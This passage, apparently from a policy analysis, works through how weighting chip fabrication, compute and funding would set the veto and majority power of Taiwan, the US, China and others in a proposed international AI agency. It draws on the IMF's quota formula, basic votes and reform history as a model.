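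Taiwan's veto at 75% depends on WireScreen's figure, which is poorly documented. Other measures of advanced production give Taiwan a smaller share. The next table changes only the fabrication measure and leaves out Taiwan's own computing power and funding.

| Fabrication measure | Taiwan's share of it | Taiwan's votes | US votes | Taiwan can block alone at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips, 2025 | 90% | 30.0% | 52.6% | 75%, 85% |
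| Foundries at 16 nm and below, 2024 | 66% | 22.0% | 55.0% | 85% |
| 5 nm and below, 2023 | 52% | 17.3% | 56.6% | 85% |
| All logic below 20 nm, 2025 | 44.8% | 14.9% | 59.7% | 85%, if it has any AI computing power to speak of |

To block a 75% decision with equal weights, Taiwan needs more than about three-quarters of whatever the agency counts as fabrication.

### Changing the weights

With the AI chip figures, Taiwan's power depends almost entirely on the weight given to fabrication. In the table, that weight rises from zero, and the rest is split equally between hosted compute and private funding.

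| Weight of fabrication | What changes above this weight |
| --- | --- |
| 3.3% | The US can no longer pass 75% decisions alone |
| 14.5% | The US can no longer pass two-thirds decisions alone |
| 16.7% | Taiwan can block at 85% |
| 27.8% | Taiwan can block at 75% |
| 36.9% | The US can no longer pass or block ordinary decisions alone |
| 37.0% | Taiwan can block at two-thirds |
| 55.6% | Taiwan can pass ordinary decisions alone |
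| 59.3% | The US can no longer block at two-thirds |
| About 70% | The US can no longer block at 75% |
| 83.9% | The US can no longer block at 85% |

With equal weights, fabrication counts for 33.3% of the mixed formula. Raising that weight by less than four percentage points would end the American majority and let Taiwan block decisions that require a two-thirds majority, so negotiators could spend months on a seemingly minor change.

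No weighting of the three measures gives China a veto. An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, and China's largest share on any one measure is 10%, which is too small for a veto. South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the Gulf states can't get a veto either, because each would need a measure in which it is strong.

If the agency counts all wafers instead of AI chips, equal weights give China 14.5% of the vote, half a point short of a veto over decisions that need 85%. China gets a veto if wafers carry more than 35.3% of the weight. If component cost replaces fabrication, South Korea has at least 18.4% of the vote and therefore a veto. If equipment sales replace fabrication, they must carry about 56% of the weight for Japan to get a veto, and about 58% for the Netherlands. Mixing therefore tends to hurt countries that dominate one narrow part of the industry, unless that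 part carries a large weight.

The order of the steps also affects the result if Taiwan stays out. If the agency averages the measures and then removes Taiwan's votes, the United States has 75.2% of the votes and can pass decisions that need 75% alone. If it removes Taiwan's factories before averaging, the United States has 61.6%, and South Korea has at least 20%, enough to veto decisions that need 85%.

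### How the IMF mixes its measures

The IMF assigns each member a quota, which sets how much the member pays in and most of its votes. Its formula for calculating quota shares dates from 2008:

calculated quota share = (0.5 × *Y* + 0.3 × *O* + 0.15 × *V* + 0.05 × *R*)^0.95, rescaled so that all shares add up to 100%

*Y* is the member's share of world GDP, averaged over three years, with 60% measured at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing-power rates. *O* is openness, or payments to and from other countries. *V* is the variability of the member's receipts and capital flows, a sign of how likely it is to need a loan. *R* is its official reserves. A member with 20% of world GDP and 10% of each of the other three measures would get 10 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 15% before compression.

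The power of 0.95 is the compression factor, which works like a square root but is much weaker. In the simplified agency, it would lower the American share from 72% to 68.9%. Adding basic votes of 5.502% would lower it further to 65.6%. Together, these small adjustments would leave the United States unable to pass two-thirds decisions alone.

The IMF's directors were so divided over compression and purchasing-power GDP that they agreed to include them for only 20 years, until 2028. They also wanted further work on whether openness should count value added instead of gross flows. An AI agency would face the same question about chips that pass through Hong Kong or Malaysia.

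Each IMF member gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the fund's unit of account) in its quota, plus its basic votes. According to the IMF's table, each of the 191 members has 1,452 basic votes. These make up nearly all of Tuvalu's 1,477 votes but less than 0.2% of the United States' 831,394.

The United States has 17.42% of the quotas in the IMF and 16.49% of the votes. Changing quotas or selling gold takes 85% of the votes, so the United States can block either. It can't block a change to the interest rate on loans alone, because that takes only 70%, according to the IMF (2016). Its share of the votes is only about 1.5 points above the 15% it needs for a veto, and it would lose that veto if basic votes made up more than about 14% of the total.

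### Why actual quotas differ from calculated ones

China has 6.40% of IMF quotas and 6.08% of the votes. Boston University researchers found that applying the current quota formula in full would raise its share of the votes to 13.84%, almost as much as the United States would have. That would endanger the American veto and bring China close to having its own. It would also take votes away from many of the poorest members, whose economies have grown slowly.

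The IMF (2023) explains that the formula only helps guide how the fund distributes quota increases. It has no direct effect on any member's quota. Any change in quotas needs 85% of the votes, and no member's quota can change without its consent. A share that has become too large therefore shrinks only when other members get bigger increases.

Governments also bargain over the results. In 2008 the United States took only the increase it needed to keep its share of the votes, and Germany, Italy and Japan gave up part of theirs. China, South Korea, Mexico and Turkey got a guaranteed minimum. Today's shares come from a 2010 negotiation, according to the Atlantic Council, and took effect only in 2016.

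In 2023 IMF members agreed to raise every quota by 50%, so nobody's share changed. The IMF's *Sixteenth General Review of Quotas* (2023) attributes this to serious disagreement about the formula. The United States still had not ratified the increase by April 2026, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair's summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026). In May the fund moved the deadline for members' consent to 15 November, as the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) records.

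IMF members have agreed to work on a new formula. But the principles the IMF (2026) published in April also include "avoiding excessive change" in any member's share in a single review. The American share of private AI funding rose by about ten percentage points in one year. An agency run like the IMF would probably spread such a jump over several reviews, or ignore it, and its founding shares could last for decades.

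One of the formula's original principles was that its results should be broadly acceptable to the members. In practice, governments calculate their shares before they agree to the weights, and those negotiating an AI agency would surely do the same.

### The argument over limiting the largest vote

Supporters of limits want other countries to have a real say. In September 2026, the finance ministers and central bank governors of the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil, called for a stronger voice for emerging economies in the IMF and World Bank, as Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026) reports. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, said in April that these institutions could no longer represent only Western interests, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026).

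The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) describes the argument that countries are less likely to borrow from a lender or follow its advice if they think a few governments run it. An AI agency would need many countries to admit inspectors, so it may depend even more on their goodwill.

The strongest argument against limits is Forethought's point that the largest holder may not join, as happened with the United States and the Seabed Authority. China's experience in finance supports this. Its share of world GDP rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, but its share of votes in the IMF and World Bank lagged far behind. The Congressional Research Service notes that China's frustration with this is widely seen as one reason it created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes. A country with 72% of the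 world's AI computing power could act on its own much more easily.

However, the United States has accepted less than its full weight before. It let its share of votes in the financial institutions fall to make room for new members and reduce its costs, while protecting its veto over major decisions. This suggests it may care more about being able to block decisions than about being able to pass them alone. In the simplified agency, a 34% cap with the excess votes redistributed equally would preserve an American veto whether decisions required a majority of two-thirds, 75% or 85%, while China would have 13.8% of the votes and no veto.

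Small countries may join even without a large share of the votes. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands joined the Chinese-led bank with about 3% and 1% of the votes, according to Forethought. But a bank lends money, and governments may be less willing to accept so few votes in an agency that can restrict their AI companies.

An agency could also keep the shares unchanged and require two majorities, one of votes and one of members. The Bretton Woods Project's *Bridging the democratic deficit* (2007) proposes this for the IMF, arguing that a new quota formula could further reduce developing countries' influence even if basic votes increased. In the simplified agency, an ordinary decision would need more than half of the votes and at least six of the eleven members. The United States could still block any decision, but it would need the support of five other members to pass one.

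The United States seems more likely to accept this than a 25% cap, because it would keep all its vetoes. But any six small members could also block a decision, with only 12% of the votes between them.
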